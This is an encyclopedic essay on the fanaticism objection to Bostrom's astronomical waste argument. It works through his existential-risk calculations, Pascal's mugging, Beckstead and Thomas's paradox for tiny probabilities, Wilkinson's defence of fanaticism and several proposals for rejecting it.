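# The fanaticism objection to Bostrom's astronomical waste argument

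## Bostrom's calculations and the charge of fanaticism

The astronomical waste argument in ethics concerns how much the far future should count in present decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in 2003 in the paper *Astronomical Waste*, and returned to it in 2013 with new figures. Bostrom argues that the universe has room for an enormous number of future lives, and that an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future) endangers all of them. Even a tiny reduction in that risk may therefore do more expected good than almost anything else a person could do.

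Critics who raise the fanaticism objection complain that the last step lets vast numbers outweigh tiny probabilities. They often compare it with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on God because any chance of an infinite reward is worth any finite stake. Bostrom's numbers are finite, but they are large enough to raise a similar worry.

### Lives lost to delay

The 2003 paper starts from the cost of waiting. Stars pour out energy whether or not anyone uses it, and Bostrom wanted to know how many lives that wasted energy could have supported. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, and put the number of its stars at 10¹³ (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). With very efficient computers, he supposed, each star could power 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs something like 10¹⁷. If conscious minds can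 run on computers, the number that the supercluster could run at one time is

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each of those minds lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss per second is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

The number is much smaller, but still huge, for someone who doubts that a computer could be conscious. Bostrom estimated that the supercluster could hold 10²³ biological humans, and the same division gives more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives for each second of delay. He relied only on the rough size of these figures, not on their exact values.

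Bostrom argued that for a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, all this is mainly a case for caution rather than for hurrying into space. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than some years or decades. A delay therefore loses a tiny part of a very long future, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years. Reducing the chance of losing it by one percentage point is then worth as much as avoiding a delay of 10 million years, which is one per cent of a billion. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because the real span is longer. A programme that brought settlement forward by a decade would be worth about a millionth as much. He therefore advised that a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce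 existential risk.

The ranking depends on counting people who do not exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people now alive, who will otherwise die of age or disease, and finds that faster development is often better for them. He argues that artificial intelligence far beyond the human level might lengthen their lives so much that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

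### What a tiny cut in the risk is worth

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sets delay aside and directly estimates the value of reducing existential risk. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. This is a simple version of totalism, the view that an outcome is better the greater the total value of all lives that ever exist, with no discount for lives distant in time.

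Bostrom also needs expected value theory to get from the value of outcomes to the value of actions. On that view, one option is better than another if the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, add up to more. A 1-in-100 chance of saving 500 people counts as five expected lives saved, so it ranks above saving four people for certain.

The first of his two calculations stays on Earth. If the planet remains habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, the future holds 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom then imagines lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

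10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

That is a hundred million lives or, in his wording, at least a hundred times the value of a million lives.

The second calculation takes in all the reachable universe and allows for brain emulations, minds that run as detailed computer copies of human brains. Bostrom's lower bound is 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and shrinks the cut in risk to one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

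10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰.

The paper, however, gives the result as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰ lives, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. Bostrom also equates 10⁵⁴ years of life with 10⁷¹ operations, but at 10¹⁷ operations per second the figure should be about 3 × 10⁷⁸, because a year has some 30 million seconds. Neither mistake weakens the argument, since the corrected product is larger and the argument does not use the number of operations again.

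The inputs to Bostrom's estimates are guesses. To estimate 10³⁴ years of biological life, he assumed one habitable planet for every thousand stars. He granted that this was debatable but argued that an error of a few orders of magnitude would hardly affect the conclusion.

Bostrom writes that "one might consequently argue" that "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" has more expected value than a guaranteed ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. Taken literally, this is too strong, because with 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake, a reduction of less than 10⁻⁴¹ is worth less than a billion lives. But even a change of 10⁻²⁰, far above that limit, would be too small for anyone to measure, so people already troubled by the reasoning will find little comfort in the limit. Bostrom adds that saving a billion people would itself slightly raise or lower existential risk, and that this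 side effect would almost certainly matter more than the direct benefit.

He draws from these sums a rule of thumb he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it only as a way of setting priorities for impersonal altruism, and says that there are clearly other moral ends. It differs from the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Because some risk of doom will always remain, that rule would have everyone plan for impending extinction, and Bostrom jokes that we ought then to start partying. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research group Forethought, criticises maxipok from a position close to Bostrom's. It argues that many other projects rival existential risk reduction in expected value, even for someone who accepts strong longtermism. Strong longtermism is Hilary Greaves and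 William MacAskill's thesis that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions we face today.

People who discuss the argument often cite a still larger number, 10⁵⁸ lives, which appears in neither paper but comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *How many lives does the future hold*, Toby Newberry traces both this figure and a lower bound of 10³⁵ biological lives to the book, and describes the estimate as an update of the 2003 work. In the passage, reposted on the forum LessWrong as *How big is the cosmic endowment*, Bostrom estimates that all the stars fast probes could reach would provide enough energy for at least 10⁸⁵ operations. He divides this by the number of operations needed to run one emulated brain for a hundred subjective years. He says the true number of lives is probably larger, assuming no alien civilisations got there first.

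### The charge

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking one of Bostrom's claims literally as a guide to policy. He later explained in *Full speed ahead!* that he meant the claim about a millionth of a percentage point.

Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) makes the unease more precise, starting with a sacrifice that most people would accept. Kayla has a cough that is probably an allergy but might be COVID-19, so she misses her mother's birthday to avoid endangering her grandfather. Her sacrifice very probably achieves nothing, but she may still be right to make it.

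Russell then considers a case with more lives at stake and a smaller chance of success. Using Bostrom's most conservative figures from 2003, he calculates that lowering existential risk by one in 10²⁴ would be better than directly saving a hundred thousand people. (The calculation works if the 10²³ humans are those alive at any one time. There would then be 10³⁰ lives over a billion years, and 10⁻²⁴ of that is a million.) Anyone who chooses to reduce the risk lets a hundred thousand people die, with a one in 10²⁴ chance that their deaths achieve anything. "This seems fanatical," Russell writes. He thinks the question also matters in practice, since money that could prevent thousands of cases of malaria might instead go to making some extreme catastrophe very slightly less likely.

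His definition of the general thesis is the one now in common use:

Fanaticism is the view that for any finite good *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite good *y* such that getting *y* with probability *p* is better than getting *x* for sure.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call nearly the same thesis "recklessness". Fanaticism is the view that for any probability, however small, some finite payoff is large enough to make up for it. How large the payoff must be depends on the probability, so someone who accepts fanaticism need not take every long shot, meaning every option with a very small chance of a very large payoff and otherwise no benefit.

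Bostrom's starting point leads directly to fanaticism. Under expected value theory, a gamble with probability *p* of an outcome worth *y* is worth *p* × *y*, which exceeds a certain *x* whenever *y* is greater than *x* ÷ *p*. Under totalism, an outcome can always be that good, because one can always imagine more happy lives. Giving up totalism would not be enough to avoid fanaticism because, as Wilkinson (2022) points out in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, many rival theories of value also set no limit on how good an outcome can be. For instance, a theory that ranks populations by their average well-being has the same problem if a single life can be good without limit. Russell separates two claims within the thesis, one about how good outcomes can be and one about how to weigh risks, and a critic may reject either.

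The thesis is also much more general than anything in the 2013 paper. Someone who takes a probability of 10⁻⁸ seriously but ignores one of 10⁻²⁰ would accept the first of Bostrom's calculations and reject the second, and would not be a fanatic in Russell's sense.

### Two muggings

A familiar reply to Pascal's wager is that infinity is the problem, because any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, however small the chance. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, wrote a short dialogue in which that reply fails because the reward is finite. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the puzzle two years before. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which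 gives Pascal an expected return of 100 happy days for the one he would give up. Pascal tries to blame the paradoxes of infinity, but the mugger's powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

A decent reply to this mugger is to believe him less the more he promises. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can), describes one version. In it, we assign roughly a 1 in 10ⁿ chance to anyone's having the power to affect 10ⁿ people, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

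Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) makes that reply harder to use, because its mugger takes his large number from Bostrom's 2013 paper and other published work. In a pub, the mugger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. He says that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill, and he asks Pascal to buy him a pint. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the brewery story one in a million, so one in a quadrillion for both. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, buying the pint would save ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99 per cent chance that humanity will die out later anyway, which reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life. He buys the pint after the mugger values that at two hundred days, though by the mugger's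 own figure of twenty thousand days to a life it should be two thousand.

The mugger then warns Pascal that the future of humanity will override his own interests for the rest of his life, because every act has some tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. Driving to one grocery shop, for example, might lead to a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with an equally silly story in favour of that shop, whose calming blue packaging might keep some future leader from making a rash decision, and suggests that such stories cancel out. The mugger replies that they would have to cancel exactly. Any remainder, multiplied by the value of the whole future, would outweigh what Pascal wants from his shopping, and might even require him to commit murder.

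The second half of the dialogue comes closest to Bostrom, who had written that if a billion people were saved, the side effects on existential risk would matter more than the rescue itself. The mugger's case is also weakest there. He is right that under expected value theory a tiny difference in risk is enough to settle the choice, but he never shows that Pascal could tell which choice of shop would make the risk lower.

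### Bostrom's own doubts

Bostrom saw the problem early, and Wilkinson reads his 2009 dialogue as a *reductio*, an attempt to discredit fanatical verdicts by showing their consequences. Bostrom also seems to have introduced this sense of the word "fanaticism". *Infinite Ethics* (2011) uses it for a rule on which any increase in the probability of an infinite good, however slight, would justify any finite sacrifice. He feared something similar "even in the finite case", where a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe would override every other concern if the catastrophe would involve enough people. He thought the finite problem was milder because, in practice, the chances of success are often too small to justify a great sacrifice for a finite good.

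Bostrom's 2013 paper includes a caveat about the passage open to this charge, the one on "even the tiniest reduction". In note 10, he writes that theories of this kind face important unresolved issues over infinite values and "extremely small chances", and that he will not discuss them there. Kacper Kowalczyk opens *Saving Fanaticism* with the calculation about a millionth of a percentage point as his example of a fanatical judgement, but adds that Bostrom does not necessarily endorse it.

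Bostrom's calculations seem best read as showing what follows if expected value theory holds even for probabilities as small as 10⁻²⁰, and he left open whether it does. He did not think existential risk was tiny, since he reported estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century as fairly typical, but the size of a risk does not determine how much one person can reduce it.

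## The case for accepting fanaticism

Even someone who rejects expected value theory may have trouble avoiding fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why with a deathbed story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

### The devil's trades

In one thought experiment, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 0.999 chance of working. That seems a good trade, as does the next, for a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1 per cent, so the *n*th ticket offers 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ. After an hour and 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a less than 10⁻²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

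Each ticket seemed better than the one before, yet the last seems far worse than the first. Accepting that the last ticket is better is a step toward fanaticism. Anyone who denies it must either refuse one of the trades or hold that betterness is not transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Refusing a trade leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, the thesis that sometimes no increase in a payoff's size can make up for a slight fall in its probability.

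The same choice arises for any kind of good that can grow without limit. If timidity is false, then for any payoff and any slight enough drop in its probability, some larger payoff more than makes up for the drop. A sequence of such trades that starts with some amount *x* for certain can reach a probability as low as one likes in finitely many steps. If betterness is also transitive, the final gamble is better than *x* for certain, as fanaticism requires.

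Beckstead and Thomas present this as a paradox and do not endorse fanaticism. They write that "all options seem deeply unpalatable". They are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think it fair for readers to become more confident in rejecting it.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timidity is worse than it first looks, because it can rule out huge gains even when very little is at risk. This answers a timid person who might say that the payoff at risk was already enormous, so that even a slight extra chance of losing it matters a great deal. Suppose a raffle ticket has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organisers change the prize so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 lives otherwise, which is surely an improvement. They make a thousand such changes in all, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one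 from the smaller. A winning ticket now saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives 99 per cent of the time and nobody otherwise. A timid person may still have to prefer the original raffle, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 0.1 to 0.099. But then at least one of the thousand changes was not an improvement, even though each put only one life at risk, with a probability of one in a thousand.

### How far the trades reach

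The trades help Bostrom less than one might expect. In his larger calculation, 10⁵⁰ expected lives are at stake and the cut in risk is 10⁻²⁰. A simplified version compares a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁵⁰ lives with saving 10⁹ lives for certain. Getting from the certain option to the gamble takes about 46,000 steps that each cut the probability by 0.1 per cent, since 0.999 to the power of 46,000 is about 10⁻²⁰. The payoff grows by a factor of 10⁴¹ over those steps, or only about 0.2 per cent per step.

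The devil offered ten times as much at each step, and that is why his trades were so tempting. How large the final payoff has to be depends on how much extra a person wants for each 0.1 per cent fall in probability:

| Extra payoff wanted at each step | Lives needed at a chance of 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much | about 10⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 per cent more | about 10²⁰⁸ |
| 0.205 per cent more | about 10⁵⁰ |
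| Just over 0.1 per cent more | just over 10²⁹ |

The last row shows the rate that expected value theory sets. Someone slightly more cautious, who wants 1 per cent more at every step, would turn down Bostrom's long shot. That person would still be a fanatic, because however small the probability, some payoff would be large enough for them to accept the gamble.

The trades look more natural when the steps are larger. Covering the same range takes about 66 steps, each of which halves the probability and slightly more than quadruples the number of lives. Many people might accept a trade like that, but halving the chance of a rescue is a substantial risk, so the intuition that a vast gain justifies a slight risk doesn't apply. One has to judge how much extra payoff makes up for the lower chance. To reach Bostrom's conclusion, one needs expected value theory or something close to it.

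### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson goes further than Beckstead and Thomas and argues that fanaticism is true. His main example is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested that minds might compute forever in the right kind of universe. A donor can give $2,000 to either of two charities. One will spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. The universe probably has the wrong structure for this to work, but there is a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, that the donation will lead to infinitely many blissful lives.

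Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice, though he admits this goes against his own intuition. His conclusion does not depend on expected value theory or on treating infinity as a number. If fanaticism is true, even a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a large enough finite number of blissful lives would outweigh saving one life for certain, and the same chance of infinitely many would be better still.

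He answers several arguments against fanaticism before giving his own case for it, which is mostly about how serious the drawbacks of rejecting it are. He does not base that case on trades like the devil's, because he concedes that a critic could simply refuse one and might think that only a small drawback.

### Changing the scale

Wilkinson's next argument starts from a principle he calls scale independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same factor. For example, if a 0.9 chance of saving two lives is better than saving one for certain, then a 0.9 chance of saving four should be better than saving two for certain. Wilkinson, who assumes totalism here, sees no reason to care less about the hundredth life than about the first, though it makes sense to do so with apples.

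If fanaticism is false, there is some sure good *v* and some probability *e* such that no payoff with probability *e* is better than *v*. A long shot with probability *e* might still beat a smaller sure good, say a thousandth of *v*. But then multiplying both payoffs by a thousand would change the ranking, because the sure good would become *v*, which no such long shot can beat.

The alternative is that no payoff with probability *e*, however vast, beats any sure good, however trivial. This keeps scale independence but makes choices extremely sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Wilkinson divides the range between *e* and 1 into steps as small as one likes. At one of these steps, no payoff at the lower probability can be better than any positive payoff at the higher one. Otherwise, a larger payoff could make up for each drop in probability, and these trades could be scaled up and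 linked to get from a sure good to a better long shot with probability *e*, which contradicts the view. Even if the two probabilities differ by only a trillionth of a per cent, an astronomical number of lives at the lower one would be no better than a moment's pleasure at the higher one.

Critics might answer that fanatics are just as sensitive to tiny differences, since they care a great deal whether a probability is zero or just above it. Wilkinson replies that the step from impossible to possible is a difference in kind. He adds that, in practice, people can rarely determine their probabilities precisely enough to know which side of such a line they are on.

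The two halves of the argument apply to different opponents. Someone who ranks gambles by bounded utility, a scale on which ever larger payoffs approach a ceiling, gives up scale independence. Someone who discounts small probabilities by ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold can keep scale independence but must accept the sudden jump. The argument is weaker against bounded utility, because anyone who accepts a ceiling already thinks the size of the stakes matters, and so won't find scale independence obvious.

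### Lives in a distant galaxy

Another argument should trouble defenders of bounded utility more. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid people must let their choices depend on what happens in places they can never affect. Beckstead and Thomas compare two options, B and C. In the table, *p* and *q* are the probabilities of two possible situations, and the entries are numbers of happy lives.

| Option | Probability *p* | Probability *q* | Otherwise |
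|---|---|---|---|
| B | *n* | *n* | 0 |
| C | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |

Let *N* be a trillion times *n*, and *q* less than a trillionth of *p*. Moving from B to C slightly lowers the chance of a payoff, from *p* + *q* to *p*, but makes the payoff enormously larger. If timidity is true, C is no better than B in some case with this structure.

Beckstead and Thomas then suppose that the *n* lives that would exist with probability *p* are in another galaxy, where nothing anyone does here will affect them. If we ignore those lives, B gives a probability *q* of creating *n* lives, while C gives more than a trillion times that probability of creating a trillion times as many. C seems obviously better, but the timid person has to deny this because of what might exist in the other galaxy.

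Russell doubts the principle behind this argument, that distant events make no difference to which option is better. He starts with a gamble W, which creates 2 happy lives if a series of coin flips gives its first head on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Gambles X and Y have the same probabilities but always create one life fewer: 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is better than either. So if the principle holds, W here with a second W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here with Y there.

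Russell then ties X and Y to one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, they swap. Each still has a half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3, and so on. But together X and Y always create as many lives as the two copies of W, so the pair of Ws cannot be better after all.

The argument from the distant galaxy survives if the principle is limited to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, because Russell's example involves infinitely many. Beckstead and Thomas say that modest exceptions might be acceptable. Russell worries that the limit seems arbitrary. If distant events can matter in infinite gambles, it is hard to see why we can ignore them in finite ones.

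### Ancient Egypt

Wilkinson gives a similar argument about the past, adapted from an objection in population ethics. If the best population is the one with the highest average well-being, then whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Most people find this absurd, since nobody can change what happened in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson similarly asks whether adding a fixed amount of past value to every outcome could change which of two gambles is better. If it could, people would need to study ancient Egypt before making choices about the present.

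Wilkinson shows that even if adding a fixed amount of value never changes the ranking of gambles, an opponent of fanaticism still cannot ignore *uncertainty* about the past. He relies on stochastic dominance, a principle few decision theorists reject. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level.

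Let *B* be the uncertain value of past events, *v* a sure payoff, and *V* the payoff of a long shot that succeeds with probability *e*, whatever the past was like. Choose any level of total value *u*. If *B* is already at least *u*, both options reach it. The sure payoff also reaches *u* when *B* falls short by no more than *v*. The long shot also reaches it when *B* falls short by no more than *V* and the gamble succeeds. So the long shot is at least as likely to reach *u* whenever

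*e* × P(*u* − *V* ≤ *B* < *u*) ≥ P(*u* − *v* ≤ *B* < *u*).

If this holds for every *u*, and the left side is larger for some *u*, the long shot stochastically dominates the sure payoff.

The sure payoff makes a difference only when past value falls just short of the level. That is rare if past value might lie almost anywhere over a huge range, and the long shot may then make up a shortfall more often, despite its small chance of success. It does so if past value follows a wide Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails thin out very slowly, and *V* is large enough.

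For example, compare one life for certain with a one in 1,000 chance of 10,000 lives, and suppose that past value has an even chance of lying within 1,000 lives of the centre of such a curve. The probability that past value falls short of the centre by less than one life, so that the certain life makes up the shortfall, is about 0.0003. The probability that the long shot makes up a shortfall is about 0.0005, and the long shot is also more likely than the certain life to do so at every other level. The ordinary bell curve, the normal distribution, would not give this result however wide it was, because far below its centre nearly every shortfall is small enough for the certain life to make up.

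If fanaticism is false, there is some sure good and some probability for which no long shot is better, however large its payoff. But if a person is uncertain in the right way about how much value there was in ancient Egypt, some long shot with that probability is better by stochastic dominance. The ranking then depends on how much the person knows about ancient Egypt, even though the choice will not affect it. Wilkinson admits that this is less bad than letting the choice depend on what actually happened there, and that people may know enough about Egypt to rule out such wide uncertainty. Christian Tarsney, whose work he draws on, applies the reasoning to the value of the whole universe, where wide uncertainty is more plausible.

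### The Indus Valley

Wilkinson's last argument relies on the fact that a person could try to remove their uncertainty about the past. He changes the example to the Indus Valley Civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and is less well known than ancient Egypt. If years of research could reveal the exact value of everything that happened there, that value would be a fixed amount added to every outcome. Whatever that value was, someone who rejects fanaticism would conclude that the long shot was no better than the sure good.

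That person already knows what they would conclude from the research. Yet until they do the research, stochastic dominance requires them to rank the long shot higher. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational and far more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell shows that fanatics have the same problem. Wilkinson's complaint seems to rest on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever one learned, it is no better now. But fanaticism allows gambles that are better than all of their possible outcomes. If two such gambles are independent and alike except that one has slightly better prizes, that one is better by stochastic dominance. Yet once someone learns its outcome, whatever it is, they will prefer the other gamble, which they have not yet run. The principle about learning and stochastic dominance therefore together imply that fanaticism is false, so the principle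 cannot serve as a premise in an argument for fanaticism.

Russell does find a weaker principle that, combined with the rule about fixed past value and some further assumptions, leads to fanaticism about either gains or losses. The principle applies only when there are finitely many things one might learn. He illustrates the result with a bounded scale on which *n* happy lives have utility −2⁻ⁿ. Adding a fixed number of lives to every outcome never changes a ranking on this scale, and the utility of happy lives cannot rise above zero. But if the scale is extended to unhappy lives by making *n* negative, utility falls without limit. A tiny chance of enough misery is then worse than any given certain loss.

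Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) argues that the premises of the Egyptology argument survive objections from Russell and Zach Goodsell. I think the exchange has weakened the Indology argument more than the Egyptology argument.

 The first needs the principle about learning that Russell turned against fanaticism, whereas the second does not.

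Wilkinson's argument, if correct, would indirectly support Bostrom's. Many philosophers reject expected value theory because it leads to fanaticism. Wilkinson argues that if fanaticism is unavoidable, it is no longer a reason to reject the theory. With Bostrom's figures, expected value theory supports his conclusion.

### Uncertainty about morality

Someone might find all these arguments inconclusive and give fanaticism only a small chance of being true. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on one popular view of moral uncertainty, even that small chance is enough to make the person's preferences fanatical.

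The view is that people should handle uncertainty about morality as they handle uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected utility. Suppose that each moral theory a person takes seriously ranks gambles by the expected value of its own utility function, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, and that the person's preferences do the same with some function *u*. Suppose also that the person respects agreement. If all the theories rank A at least as high as B, the person does not prefer B, and if at least one of them also ranks A strictly higher, the person prefers A. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then gives

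*u* = *α*₁*u*₁ + *α*₂*u*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where every weight *α* is above zero. If one of the theories is fanatical, its utility function has no ceiling. Multiplying it by a small weight does not give it one, and adding functions that do have ceilings cannot hold the total down. So *u* has no ceiling either, and the person's preferences are fanatical. Cutting the weight to a ten-billionth of what it was only means that the payoff must be roughly ten billion times larger.

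Beckstead and Thomas assume here that all the theories count a bigger payoff as better, or at least that none counts it as worse without limit. Otherwise a theory on which extra lives are bad might cancel out one on which they are good. Even then, the argument shows only that some payoff is large enough. Whether 10⁵⁰ lives would be enough depends on the weights, which the theorem does not fix.

One can also reject the use of expected utility for moral uncertainty. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a rule called My Favourite Theory, on which people should follow the moral theory they find most likely. A person who thinks timidity more likely than not could then ignore fanaticism, but following the rule sometimes means ignoring an option that every other theory favours and the favourite does not oppose. Brian Weatherson doubts that there are any interesting rules about how preferences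 should reflect moral uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their argument may count in favour of such alternatives, since a person who already finds fanaticism incredible could take the argument as a reason not to use expected utility for moral uncertainty.

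## The case for rejecting fanaticism, and the rules that avoid it

### The plain intuition

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Giving up a great and certain good for a gamble that will almost surely fail looks like a mistake, however large the prize. Wilkinson, who shares this intuition, suspects that it is the most persuasive objection to fanaticism.

His reply is that people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Beckstead and Thomas add that in any real case with such high stakes, a sensible person would wonder whether someone was tricking them. The unease may come from such doubts,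 which philosophers' examples leave out.

These studies show that people wrongly ignore chances of 1 per cent, but not that ignoring a chance of 10⁻²⁰ is wrong. Distrusting our intuitions also weakens the case for fanaticism, because the devil's trades rely on intuitions about slight changes in probability and about payoffs too large to imagine.

Kowalczyk defends fanaticism but thinks unease about it is often reasonable. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, or 1.25 lives in expectation. If the expert's probability could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the true expectation could be anywhere between 0.25 and 2.25 lives. Nobody could then be confident that the donation is better than a certainty of saving one life.

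This explanation works when the options are close in value, but in Bostrom's larger calculation they are not. Even if the cut in risk were 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of 10⁻²⁰, it would still save ten billion lives in expectation. An error would matter only if an action meant to lower the risk actually raised it.

### Room for error

Nicholas Smith argues that any decision rule must allow a small margin of error in its numbers, because nobody can work out exact probabilities for every outcome. Everyone agrees that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. If the rule about zero needs a margin too, they may also ignore outcomes with a probability below some small threshold *t*.

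This conflicts with fanaticism only if the threshold *t* is the same for every choice. Smith seems to prefer a threshold that varies and, when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, is always lower than the probability of the least likely one. A fanatic can accept such a threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon defended a fixed threshold, which fanatics must reject.

Wilkinson replies that a fixed threshold conflicts with Smith's own demand for tolerance. The rule "ignore anything below *t*" contains a number, so it too needs a margin of error, and people may ignore anything below 2*t*. The same reasoning extends the permission to 3*t*, 4*t* and eventually to every outcome. Tolerance would also permit gambles that even expected value theory forbids. If a person may choose a 0.1 chance of some prize over a small sure good, they may also choose a slightly lower chance of the same prize,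 then a lower one still, and so on.

Smith's defenders could answer that *t* is already the margin of error and doesn't need a margin of its own. But they would then be allowing one rule to be exact, and would have to explain why the rule about zero cannot be exact too.

### One short life

A common argument for expected value theory is that someone who takes the same gamble often enough will almost certainly average close to its expected value, so maximising expected value seems a good policy in the long run. Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and not for long. A gamble with a one in a billion chance of success will probably never pay off in a lifetime of attempts, so a person who cares how their life actually goes has reason to refuse it.

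Wilkinson grants that this has force when people choose for themselves. He thinks it has less force in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. If they all take long shots, some will succeed.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, concludes that the long-run argument works only for some kinds of gamble, because even a very large number of attempts may not make a win likely. In one example, Satan offers to toss a coin for humanity every fifty years. Heads would bring a million times Graham's number of happy planets, and tails would bring fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. The chance that heads will ever come up in 20 million tosses is one in Graham's number, which is far too large to write out. Pascal maximises expected utility and accepts every time, so humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. Satan makes the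 offer on other planets too, with the same result.

Wilkinson's reply also fits Bostrom's case poorly. Long shots average out when they are independent, but everyone who tries to reduce existential risk on Earth is betting on the same future. If ten billion people each cut the risk by 10⁻²⁰, together they would cut it by 10⁻¹⁰, and their efforts would still almost certainly make no difference.

### A gamble better than all its prizes

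Some of the trouble with fanaticism has nothing to do with intuitions about small chances. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic must give up one of two principles that are hard to deny:

- If option A is sure to turn out at least as well as option B, whatever happens, then A is at least as good as B.
- If A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B.

They derive the conflict from a version of the St Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a game with an infinite expected payoff. If fanaticism is true, then for any payoff *x*₀ there is a payoff *x*₁ large enough that a half chance of it is better than *x*₀ for certain. There is also an *x*₂ such that a quarter chance of it is better than *x*₁ for certain, an *x*₃ such that an eighth chance of it is better than *x*₂ for certain, and so on without end. For someone who follows expected value theory,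 the payoffs could begin 1, 3, 13, 105 and 1,681 lives.

Let G be a gamble that gives *x*₁ with probability 1/2, *x*₂ with probability 1/4, *x*₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. G is sure to do at least as well as a gamble that gives 13 lives with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. By the first principle, G is at least as good as that gamble, which is better than 3 lives for certain, so G is also better than 3 lives. Likewise, the 1/8 chance of 105 lives makes G better than 13 lives, and the same reasoning shows that G is better than every prize it can give. By the second principle, G is then better than itself, which is impossible.

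The proof requires a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes, but not expected value theory or an infinite prize. Fanatics will probably give up the second principle. Beckstead and Thomas find it slightly less compelling than the first, but they still consider the result a serious objection to fanaticism.

### Any chance of infinity

Fanaticism concerns finite payoffs, but Wilkinson's reasoning about Dyson's Wager extends it to infinite ones. Any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, therefore beats every sure finite good. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession.

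One more assumption makes the result stronger. Suppose A is better than B whenever A is at least as good if some event happens and better if it does not. Then even the slightest increase in the probability of an infinite payoff outweighs any finite good.

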